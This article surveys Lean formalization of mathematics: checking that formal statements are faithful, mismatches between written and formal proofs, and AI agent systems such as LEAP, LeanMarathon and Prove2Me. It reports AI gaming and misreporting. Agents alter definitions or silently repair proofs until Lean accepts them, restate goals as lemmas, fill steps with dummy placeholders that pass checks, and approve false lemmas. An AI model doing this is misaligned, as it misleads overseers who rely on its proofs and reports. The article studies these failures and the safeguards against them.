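Buzzard considered Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups was right. There is a good argument for this view, although it seems circular because a proof can only establish the statement as written.

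If someone had mistyped the definition of a sporadic group so that it described a different group, the real group would be missing from the list. Since the real group is finite and simple, the theorem that every finite simple group appears on the list would be false, and nobody could have proved it (unless Lean has a flaw). A proof therefore rules out every mistake that leaves a group off the list, and most slips in these detailed definitions would have done that.

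A proof of the theorem does not catch mistakes that make the list too long. The list should include only the alternating groups on at least five symbols, because the one on four symbols is not simple. If the Lean version had left out "at least five", the theorem would still be true and the proof would still work. In the extreme case, one entry could be a condition that every group satisfies, which would make the theorem trivial. A reader can quickly rule out the extreme case. Proofs that each listed group is simple, like those in Höhn's atlas, would rule out the milder mistake. To use Höhn's proofs, somebody would first have to prove that Höhn's groups are the same as Tau Ceti's.

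A proof is thus better evidence that the formal statement is right when the likely mistakes would make the statement false. They do in the first Fermat attempt, but the mistake in Karazoupis's Goldbach statement is what makes the proof possible. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures audit, four could not be proved as stated, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained at least as difficult, and three were weaker than intended. Even if provers had proved all 96 provable statements, 10 of them would have been unfaithful.

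It also matters whether the prover could change the statement. An AI agent that gets stuck may alter a definition until its proof goes through, and after enough changes the proof is little evidence for the intended theorem. A proof is much better evidence if somebody locked the definitions before work on it began. An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to check the statement again.

### What a reader of a blueprint needs to check

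Most nodes of a large blueprint do not need this much care, and it would be impossible to give it to all of them. Before accepting the main theorem, a reader has to check its statement, the statements of the lemmas that still lack a Lean proof, and every definition that any of these statements uses, directly or through other definitions, down to those in Mathlib.

A reader does not have to check the proved lemmas in between. Misstating one may cause a later proof to fail, but it cannot make T false. The same goes for definitions that appear only in proved lemmas. In the blueprint about addition, while `succ_plus` still has a `sorry`, a reader has to check `Num`, `plus`, `plus_comm` and `succ_plus`, and can ignore `zero_plus`.

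An unproved lemma has no such protection. Even if the lemma is true in the literature, its Lean statement may be wrong, and a reader may then approve the published theorem while the proof uses a different one. *Formal Conjectures* warns that the same risk remains for open problems until somebody supplies a full proof. Proved lemmas need checking again if the prose argument for an unproved node cites them, because readers will assume that the lemmas mean what their names suggest.

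A theorem with a short statement can still take a lot of work to check if its proof relies on unproved lemmas. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only addition and powers, so a reader of a complete formal proof would have to check only two lines. But Buzzard's project assumes results such as Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves, so a reader also has to check the Lean statements of those results and the definitions they use. Once one of these results is proved in Lean, the reader no longer has to check its statement or any definitions needed only for that statement.

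## Whether the formal proof follows the written argument

A blueprint pairs each lemma in prose with a Lean declaration, but leanblueprint checks only that the declaration exists, and Lean does not compare the written proof with the formal one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. It accepts any valid proof, whether or not it follows the author's argument, so a node can turn green while the written proof is wrong.

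### A correct Lean proof of a badly argued theorem

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) constructs such a case on purpose. Its theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. In the written proof, −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are at least 0. The theorem is true, but the proof swaps the multiplicities of the roots, since the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). It is also false that both factors are at least 0, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1.

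They gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A Lean proof with the correct factorization can be as short as this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ -1) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
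```

The procedure `ring` checks algebraic identities. If the second line had the exponents from the written proof, `ring` would fail there and expose the mistake, which the model's repair hid.

In another test the written proof was correct. The theorem is that the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0 for any real symmetric matrix A. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, so the total becomes the sum of the squares of its diagonal entries. The model's Lean proof instead uses symmetry to show that the total is the sum of the squares of all the original entries. Both proofs work, but the Lean proof does not check the written one, because it does not include the change of coordinates.

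Bastounis and colleagues attribute such substitutions to the way AI systems formalize proofs. A system drafts a Lean proof using the written argument as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. This process does not reward keeping the author's argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The same thing can happen to individual lemmas in a long proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time while its energy stays bounded. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running on an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6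 Astra then formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code. One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which takes a smooth function F with average 0 on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and finds the function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The lemma then bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5.

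The Lean proof needs one more derivative of F than the paper because it bounds a sum over waves differently. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k. Finding φ can make a wave larger by a factor of about 1 + |k|, which uses one derivative of F, and differentiating the result m times uses m more. With the paper's m + 4 derivatives, three are left over, so the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and their sum converges because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, which requires the extra derivative. The paper's count appears to be right, so the Lean version is probably just a more cautious estimate, but Lean has not checked the bound as the paper states it.

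The mismatch in the pressure-flux bound goes deeper. This bound belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. It limits how much the difference between the solutions can contribute through the pressure near the edge of a region of size R. With A for the size of the difference's gradient in the region, B for the size of the difference itself, and C for a constant, the two versions are:

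```
Paper:  (C/R) · [(B + 1)·√B + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
Lean:   C · [(√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]
```

The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A. Elsewhere the paper bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean version would require a bound on A in terms of B. The paper's proof cites a general theorem about the Riesz transforms, operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about them, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, and then needs an inequality that brings in the gradient. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's bound holds only at almost every time.

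Bastounis and colleagues call these mistranslations, but they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, and it described each of these two in about three minutes, but checking them by hand was delicate and slow. Two examples don't show how common such mismatches are in the paper, and the researchers did not try to measure this.

### When the difference matters

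If the Lean statement is right and the Lean proof is complete, the headline theorem holds even if the proof doesn't follow the paper or the paper contains mistakes. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI's Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures, so nobody had adapted it to fit the proof.

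A mismatch between the two does matter to people who want to learn from the proof. Someone who studies the written proof about the cubic learns a false factorization, and the green node beside it makes the mistake more convincing. Mathematicians often care more about the methods in a proof than about whether the theorem is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, for example, Bastounis and colleagues would find it worse to accept an incorrect written proof because of unrelated Lean code than to have a correct Lean proof that nobody can understand. Alpöge's Lean proof came without a paper, so it avoided the first problem but left people with the second.

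People who reuse a lemma also need its written and Lean versions to agree. Suppose a mathematician has a sequence of functions whose derivatives up to order m + 4 are uniformly bounded, while the next derivative grows without bound. The lemma in OpenAI's paper gives a single bound for all the solutions, but the Lean version does not. If the mathematician cites the paper because "it was checked in Lean", the new result rests on a lemma that Lean has not checked.

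A mismatch between the formal and written arguments is most dangerous when only part of the proof is formalized. Lean would reject a later step that used the m + 4 bound when only the m + 5 bound is available, but a prose step can cite the paper for the m + 4 bound. The main theorem may then depend on a bound that Lean has not checked.

### Why perfect translation is impossible in general

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

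Bastounis and colleagues use an artificial kind of text in their argument. Its author picks a polynomial p from a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then no such smallest number exists and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the remark.

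The translator therefore has to know whether n exists. They prove that, for k of at least 9, no program can decide this for every polynomial on the list, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The device could determine whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, because that depends on whether a search for one ever stops. The translator could, for example, use it to try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an n without a solution if there was one. If there was none, it would go on forever and never refuse, as it should. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" make the question undecidable even with stronger devices, and this continues without limit as layers are added.

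The theorem applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but not to one that can leave a question open. In the example, such a translator could add the existence of n as an explicit assumption or put it in a separate node marked `sorry`. Lean would then accept the remark about r as a conditional theorem, and readers could see what remained unproved.

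The theorem also describes only the worst case over an infinite list of texts, not how often such a text occurs. Despite Turing's result, programmers can still prove that a particular program halts. Similarly, mathematicians who define a number as the smallest with some property usually prove that it exists, so a translator only has to follow their proof. The theorem does not explain the cubic, matrix or Navier–Stokes examples either, because the difficulty there was not a number that might fail to exist. In those examples, the AI system changed an argument that it could have tried to translate as written.

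Lean's default values, which also cause mistakes in ordinary statements, are a more practical danger. Bastounis and colleagues take the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which has a solution for every n, so the author's smallest number does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark without warning.

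### How often AI systems repair ordinary proofs

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often AI systems silently correct what they are asked to translate. They took written solutions to competition and textbook-style problems and changed one number or symbol in each, often making a step false. Then they asked seven models to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean, and another model recorded whether the translation kept the change.

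Five of the seven were general-purpose or theorem-proving models. They restored the original in about 94% of the outputs that could be classified. Two systems built to translate proofs did better, though both still restored the original more often than not:

| System | Edits that survived translation |
|---|---|
| Average of the five other models | 6.3% |
| ProofFlow | 26.1% |
| ProofBridge | 41.8% |

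In one case the edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 2². When the researchers instead deleted the reasons for a step, the models usually supplied their own. The models kept edits to the theorem's statement more often, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also changed most edited statements back to the originals.

These figures may overstate the problem, because the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to repair the proof. The problems were also short, and most of the models were small. But better models may not be more faithful, since a model that is better at mathematics can repair a proof more easily.

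In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of these books, but the Lean user Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. The criticism came from a discussion among Lean users rather than a systematic audit, but it shows that AI checkers can miss errors that a specialist soon finds.

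### Making Lean follow the text

Mao and colleagues tried to force the formal proof to follow the written one. Their system, Pistis, translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. They illustrate the difficulty with Proposition 6 of Book I, which states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. Lean also accepts a very short, unrelated proof that lays the triangle on its own mirror image.

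Pistis divides the written proof into steps and requires each to have a formal counterpart. Mao and colleagues set five conditions:

- The steps, put together in order, make up the whole written proof.
- Each step makes one claim.
- The formal version of each claim and of its assumptions means the same as the prose.
- The formal claims come in the same order as the written ones.
- Each proposition that Euclid cites for a step is available in Lean before that step.

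A script can check the first, fourth and fifth conditions. The second and third depend on meaning, so people, or an AI model in their place, have to judge them.

Pistis found at least 52 gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, two of which were mistaken citations in the modern edition. One proof cites Proposition 9 of Book I, about halving an angle, where it needs Proposition 10, about halving a line. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof that wrongly claimed an angle was a right angle. In blind comparisons, 14 reviewers with experience of Lean and geometry judged that Pistis's proofs represented the textbook better than an earlier system's proofs 73% of the time.

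Mao and colleagues think complete faithfulness is unattainable, because a formal proof has to fill in steps that the author left out. Their conditions are necessary for faithfulness but do not guarantee it. Euclid's proofs are also short and use few basic objects, so they are much easier to follow step by step than a research paper.

A detailed blueprint can also help show where the formal proof departs from the written argument. If the factorization of the cubic had its own node, the AI system could not prove the false version in Lean. It would have to leave the node open or change its statement, and anyone who compared that statement with the prose could see the change. With a single node for the whole proof, the repair stays hidden. An inferred dependency graph, like the one LeanArchitect produces, could expose the substitution in the matrix example if the change of coordinates had its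 own node, because no arrow would lead from that node to the Lean proof.

*ProofFlow* (2025) describes a system that builds such a graph automatically by splitting a written proof into lemmas and recording which ones depend on others. The system formalizes the lemmas separately, but Mao and colleagues object that it does not check whether each Lean proof uses the premises in the graph. Gui and colleagues' results also suggest that preserving a proof's structure does not preserve its details. *FaithSieve* (2026) more directly asks an AI model whether each Lean statement matches the written step. The model scores features such as the objects involved, the direction of each implication and the roles of assumptions and conclusions.

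### Matching prose with Lean at scale

*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches statements across a much larger body of mathematics: 11.7 million statements from research papers and about 388,000 Lean declarations. An AI model writes a one-line summary of each, and the system looks for summaries with similar meanings. GPT-5.4 then judges the most promising pairs. It accepted 47,952 of 100,799 pairs (48%), and 87% of those with a similarity score of at least 0.9.

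Kurgan and colleagues also tested the search on pairs that people had already linked in blueprints. Given a Lean declaration, the system ranked the linked prose statement first 43.5% of the time and in the top ten 69.9% of the time. These figures understate how often it found a suitable statement, because some of the other results it ranked first were also valid matches.

The system is useful for finding candidates, but an overseer cannot rely on it to confirm a match. It accepts "inexact" pairs, including special cases and generalizations, so it could match the m + 4 bound with the m + 5 bound. The summaries often omit the conditions that separate a correct lemma from a nearly correct one. A mathematician checked ten of GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with eight, but ten is too few to estimate the error rate reliably. The system also matches only statements, so it cannot detect a substituted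 proof like the one for the cubic.

In a separate test, Kurgan and colleagues asked a model to write Lean statements for 24 theorems from plain descriptions. Without the search, 22 of the statements compiled, but only five were correct. With the search, the model got eight right.

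## How AI agents build and complete proof graphs

AI systems now write whole blueprints, including lemmas that appear in no paper. They use agents, which are language models that can edit files, run tools such as Lean and act on the results. Most of these systems work in a loop:

1. A model reads the theorem, and often a written proof, and drafts a graph of definitions and lemmas.
2. It states each node in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean checks that the statements compile.
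3. Provers, which may be specialized systems or copies of the same model, try to replace each `sorry`.
4. Failures go back to the planning model as compiler errors, counterexamples or just a list of unproved lemmas.
5. The planner splits lemmas that are too hard, corrects false ones and sends the new graph to the provers.

In the blueprint about addition, for example, a planner might write the second lemma as (m + 1) + n = m + n by mistake, and a prover could refute it with m = n = 0.

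### Taylor's theorem and the cost of poor feedback

Zhu and colleagues tried this loop on Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives. Mathlib had only the one-variable version, and they wanted one for functions of several variables, with the exact error written as an integral.

GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof in prose and then a Lean file of tagged lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Aristotle tried to fill the gaps, and GPT-5 Pro revised the graph around the lemmas that were still unproved. Aristotle then proved all but three nodes.

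The remaining failures occurred because GPT-5 Pro had used `deriv`, Lean's ordinary derivative, for functions that were known to be differentiable only on an interval. At an endpoint, the ordinary derivative also depends on the function outside the interval. For example, |x| has slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, but it has a corner at 0, so `deriv` returns the default value 0 there. Lean's `derivWithin` considers only the interval and returns 1. The researchers corrected the false statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

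Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint did not reliably fix such mistakes, partly because Aristotle reported little more than which nodes it had failed to prove, which did not show whether a lemma was false or just hard to prove. Zhu and colleagues suggest returning counterexamples or naming missing lemmas. This was only one theorem, but the graph narrowed the problem to a few nodes that people could inspect.

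### LEAP's alternative plans

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives its model more feedback and can keep several plans for the same theorem. The system uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, throughout. It first tries to prove a goal directly by writing a prose proof, translating it into Lean and revising it in response to compiler errors. If this fails, it proposes lemmas and writes a Lean proof of the goal that assumes them. Lean must accept that proof, with `sorry` only in the new lemmas, before the lemmas enter the graph. Each lemma then becomes a new goal.

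A goal can have several alternative sets of lemmas, and proving every lemma in any one set proves the goal. Computer scientists call this structure an AND-OR graph. If one set fails, LEAP tries another and can reuse any lemma it has already proved.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems, which Lean experts had stated by hand. Half were in a basic set and half in an advanced set:

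| System | Basic set solved | Advanced set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, up to 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without sharing lemmas between branches | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Sharing lemmas helped LEAP solve three more basic problems and five more advanced ones, but the sets are small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Compiler feedback also helped. Gemini solved 36.6% of the basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 20.0% in 128 separate attempts. Giving it a correct prose proof to translate did not raise the 20.0% success rate from separate attempts.

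LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in which the median score was 2 out of 120. Gemini on its own solved none of them. Axiom's system and Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, with reported total running times of 2,682 and 3,889 minutes, compared with 822 for LEAP.

Lean does not check whether a plan makes a problem easier. It accepts a proof of a goal from a lemma that merely restates the goal, so LEAP has another model review each plan. In a test without this reviewer on a hard Putnam problem, LEAP unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back up, producing a lemma that was the original goal under a different name. It repeated this until it ran out of budget, and it failed in all eight attempts. With the reviewer, it had needed only two attempts. This was a single problem, but a human overseer could be misled in the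 same way by a graph in which every node is green except one that restates the theorem.

### LeanMarathon's editing rules

LEAP's experts supplied the statements of its main theorems. Formalizing a research paper can involve hundreds of new statements, and a change to one can break proofs elsewhere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, divide the work among four kinds of agent that share one Lean file. Each has limited editing rights:

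| Agent | Task | What it may edit |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | Drafts the graph from the paper and the target theorems | The whole file, leaving every proof as a placeholder |
| Target-Reviewer | Compares the main Lean statements with the target theorems | Nothing |
| Worker | Proves one node after its dependencies have proofs | That node's prose and proof, and helper lemmas placed just before it |
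| Refiner | Repairs faults that other agents report | The part of the graph affected by the fault |

A Worker cannot change the Lean statement it has to prove. It first compares the statement with the prose and the node's role in the graph, then tries simple cases that might refute it. If it finds a fault, it files a report instead of a proof. When a repair breaks an existing proof, the Refiner must replace the whole proof with a placeholder. These limits let Workers prove nodes in parallel, and the researchers merged 135 of the Workers' changes without a conflict.

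Every change has to pass an automatic check before it is merged into the main file. The check compiles the code and rejects the change if the lemmas cited in the prose differ from those Lean finds in the proof. It also rejects any lemma that nothing later uses, since agents that stray from the argument tend to leave such lemmas behind.

This comparison could have automatically exposed the wrong statement in the Erdős 392 work if the prose had cited the surrounding lemmas. But a Worker is allowed to edit the prose, so it can pass the gate by deleting the citations. The rule ensures that the prose and the code cite the same lemmas, but it doesn't show which one, the prose or the code, matches the source.

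Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two recent papers about Erdős problems. In three runs, it proved 258 theorems and lemmas, including all seven target theorems. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624 in model usage. Aristotle received the same papers and targets and failed on both, after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other.

In one run, a Worker reported a gap in a published proof. The proof chose a position R in a sequence and then used the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ throughout a block ending at R + 1. The choice of R guaranteed the bound at R + 1 but not at R. The Refiner repaired the argument by changing the lemma that selects R.

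But most faults came from the agents. In its reports on the largest run, the Refiner attributed 26 of 32 faulty regions to blueprints that had diverged from a sound argument, and the other six to gaps in the paper. One statement was supposed to restrict a random process that moves from number to number, but a process that never moved satisfied it.

An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about 12 days on one of the papers without proving any of its targets. The Refiner could not read the paper and invented mathematics that was not in it. The Workers could give up on a node if they estimated that the proof would be too long, and they overused this rule. With both features changed, LeanMarathon finished the same paper in about three days. Because both changed at once, the comparison does not show how much each change helped.

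In one failed run, LeanMarathon's gate accepted work that proved nothing useful. The agents were formalizing OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which relies on number theory that is mostly missing from Mathlib. LeanMarathon forbids extra axioms, so the agents could not openly assume the missing results. Instead, they represented a number field with a dummy record and filled a key step with placeholder values. This passed the gate, but the run stalled when later steps needed a real number field. Buzzard's approach to Fermat's Last Theorem, which lists its assumptions, would have made the gap much clearer.

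### Human review in the tensor network project

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used agents to formalize a theorem from quantum physics. A matrix-product state uses a set of matrices to describe a chain of quantum particles, and different sets can describe the same states. The theorem says that two sets in a certain standard form, Aⁱ and Bⁱ, describe the same states exactly when there is one invertible matrix X such that Bⁱ = X Aⁱ X⁻¹ for every i.

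An orchestrator assigned work to agents that searched Mathlib, wrote proofs, simplified code and kept the blueprint consistent with Lean. The agents proved a special case using a classical theorem in algebra, which was not the usual approach in the physics literature. They could not complete the full proof from a review article alone, so the physicists also gave them the original papers.

The core development has about 62,000 lines of Lean, within a library of about 227,000 lines. Lu and colleagues put the model cost of the whole library at $20,206 and estimate that the theorem accounted for $5,548 of this.

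The physicists reviewed the 150-page blueprint in six rounds, with help from AI reviewers, but did not write any Lean. They found 10 to 30 problems in each round, mostly missing conditions, mismatched definitions or claims that were too general.

The mistakes that took the most work to fix came from assumptions made early in the project. The agents assumed they could normalize the matrices in two ways at once, which is impossible for most of the matrices the theorem covers. Lean accepted their theorem because it was true under that assumption. Removing the assumption meant reorganizing many later proofs.

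The agents also replaced a comparison at every finite chain length with one in the limit of infinite length. They found the right approach only after the physicists pointed out that the definition was wrong. In other places the Lean statements were correct, but the blueprint prose had changed during repeated edits.

The project shows that people can find serious mistakes in an AI-written formalization without reading its proofs. It gives less evidence about weak overseers, because these reviewers were experts, and Cirac had coauthored all three main sources for the theorem.

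### Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University develops tools for formalization, led the attempt to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with Claude. Early efforts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, came from those efforts. The team succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group developed.

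Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Prove2Me* that when many agents fill gaps in a shared set of files, a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and the agents interfere with each other's edits. Prove2Me instead stores each theorem statement separately, and no one can change it after publication. Agents can submit a proof, a disproof or a sketch that derives the theorem from other statements on the platform. Any of those statements that still lacks a proof becomes a task that another agent can take.

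The run started on August 7, 2026 and lasted 11 days, with dozens of Claude agents working in parallel. People wrote the one-line statement of the main theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* and the announcement give these figures:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
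| Theorems proved on the platform | About 30,300 |
| Theorems used in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Supporting lemmas inside the proof files | About 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean in the version checked in August | About 13 million, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Model output | About 6 billion tokens |

The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Ribet's theorem then implies that a particular kind of modular form must exist, but no such form does. Mazur's theorem establishes a condition that the argument needs.

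Agents wrote the intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked them before anyone tried to prove them. These checks caught several false statements. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

That evening, about 90 minutes before the proof was complete, an agent reported that it had approved another false statement. It had assumed that two maps are equal if they agree after their outputs are multiplied by r, but on these objects multiplication by r can send different points to the same point.

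The agents also misjudged how much work remained, so an overseer relying on their estimates would have misjudged it too. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that the lemma as stated needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. An agent finished another step in just over two hours, though it had been expected to take weeks.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so Anthropic also tested the proof as a whole. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one Lean project, which was set to fail if anything used `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. Comparator confirmed the final statement, and nanoda accepted the whole proof.

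Buzzard, who had compiled the code, also ran comparator. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof passed and that his version had over 13.4 million lines. He notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, while an earlier Lean formalization covers the smaller odd primes. In his view, the work adds essentially nothing to the mathematics, since number theorists already trusted the proof, but it shows how much AI systems can now formalize.

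The finished code is difficult to learn from. Anthropic removed the code's comments before release because they mixed mathematics with the agents' project notes. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. The versions of Ribet's and Mazur's theorems cover only what this proof needs, and the repository includes a warning against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems.

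### Which parts of a proof agents choose

LeanMarathon assigns nodes to its Workers. When an agent joins a human project, it may have to choose what to work on. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, compared such choices with those of people. They took the saved histories of nine Lean projects, stopped before each human change and asked an AI agent to take the next step. They then compared its changes with what the people had done:

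| Measure | Humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified declarations that contained `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Changes not connected to another declaration changed in the same step | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Declarations removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

The agents mostly filled marked gaps, while people often worked on the lemmas around them. The agents also favored nodes near the basic assumptions or the final theorem over the densely connected nodes in between, where Gyevnár and DeDeo expect the core ideas of a proof to be.

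People sometimes leave a `sorry` because they expect to change the statement, so filling it can waste effort. Depending on the model, 25% to 48% of the declarations whose `sorry` an agent chose to work on later had their statements changed. Until then, the agent's proof could turn the node green and make the statement look more settled than it was.

The agents had only a vague instruction, and a clearer one might have changed their choices. The models are older than the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and they may have seen some of the projects during training. The study shows that capable agents do not automatically share a team's priorities, but it does not show what they would do with careful instructions.

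### Reviewing statements that AI agents invent

Intermediate statements need no human review once the whole proof is complete. Chen and colleagues rely on this in Prove2Me's "missions", where a human reviews the main theorem, the definitions it needs and a set of important milestone lemmas, and agents can then add other lemmas freely.

Prove2Me also helps reviewers who cannot read Lean well. An agent translates a Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, so it cannot simply repeat what the statement was supposed to say. The reviewer then compares the translation, which may contain mistakes, with the source. For one statement about an Erdős problem, the translation made clear that two sets did not have to be related and that the case n = 0 was included.

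This does not work as well for a lemma that an agent has invented, because there is no source to compare it with. The reviewer has to decide whether the lemma is true, not just whether someone has copied it correctly. A matching prose description helps little, particularly if an agent has edited the prose to fit the Lean statement, as LeanMarathon's Workers may do.

If the Fermat run had stopped on its last morning, the main theorem would still have depended on unproved statements in the sections on Ribet's theorem and Wiles's method. The agents had written those statements and many of the definitions they relied on, and were still finding false lemmas that day. A human reviewer would have had to examine all of those statements and definitions before accepting the theorem.

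Reviewed milestones can limit how much a reviewer has to judge. Suppose Lean has checked a proof of the main theorem that assumes a set of milestones, but agents have only partly proved one milestone using their own lemmas. A reviewer can ignore those lemmas and treat the whole milestone as the remaining gap. This gives up the partial progress on that milestone, but the reviewer then has to judge only a statement that people chose and checked before the agents began.

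## What formalization costs and the de Bruijn factor

The more of a proof agents formalize, the less a reviewer has to judge. How much to leave informal therefore depends partly on how much work and money formalization takes. People have measured this by the length of formal proofs, by hours of work and, more recently, by the price of running AI models. The measures can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same piece of mathematics.

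### Measuring the length of a formal proof

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it formalizes. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician whose Automath system for checking proofs by computer dates from 1968. He called the ratio a "loss factor" and thought it might be 10 or 20. He cared more that it stayed constant, so that the later chapters of a book needed no more formal text per page than the early ones.

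The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, gave the ratio a precise definition. He takes the TeX source of the prose and the text of the formal version, compresses both files with the program gzip, and divides the second size by the first. Compression removes accidents of layout and naming. For example, the TeX command for the symbol ⇔ has 15 characters, while a formal language may write `<=>`. Wiedijk measured three texts both ways:

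| Text | Proof assistant | Ratio of original files | Ratio of compressed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

He concluded that the two ratios were about the same, but that holds only for the first text. For the others, the uncompressed ratio is about one and a half times as large.

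Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* extends the list to ten formalizations. Six have factors between 3.1 and 4.1. The others range from 0.44, for a page of number theory, to 8.8, for a passage of topology. He suspected that people choose texts their system can handle, which would make the usual value of four partly a result of that choice.

A factor below 1 is still unusual. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports one for a proof of 240 lines, about 53 of which prove things that the original paper left out. An earlier project had already formalized the background theory, and Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool found many of the proofs automatically. The factor is also lower because the original paper's length includes a literature review and a bibliography.

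### Forty hours per page

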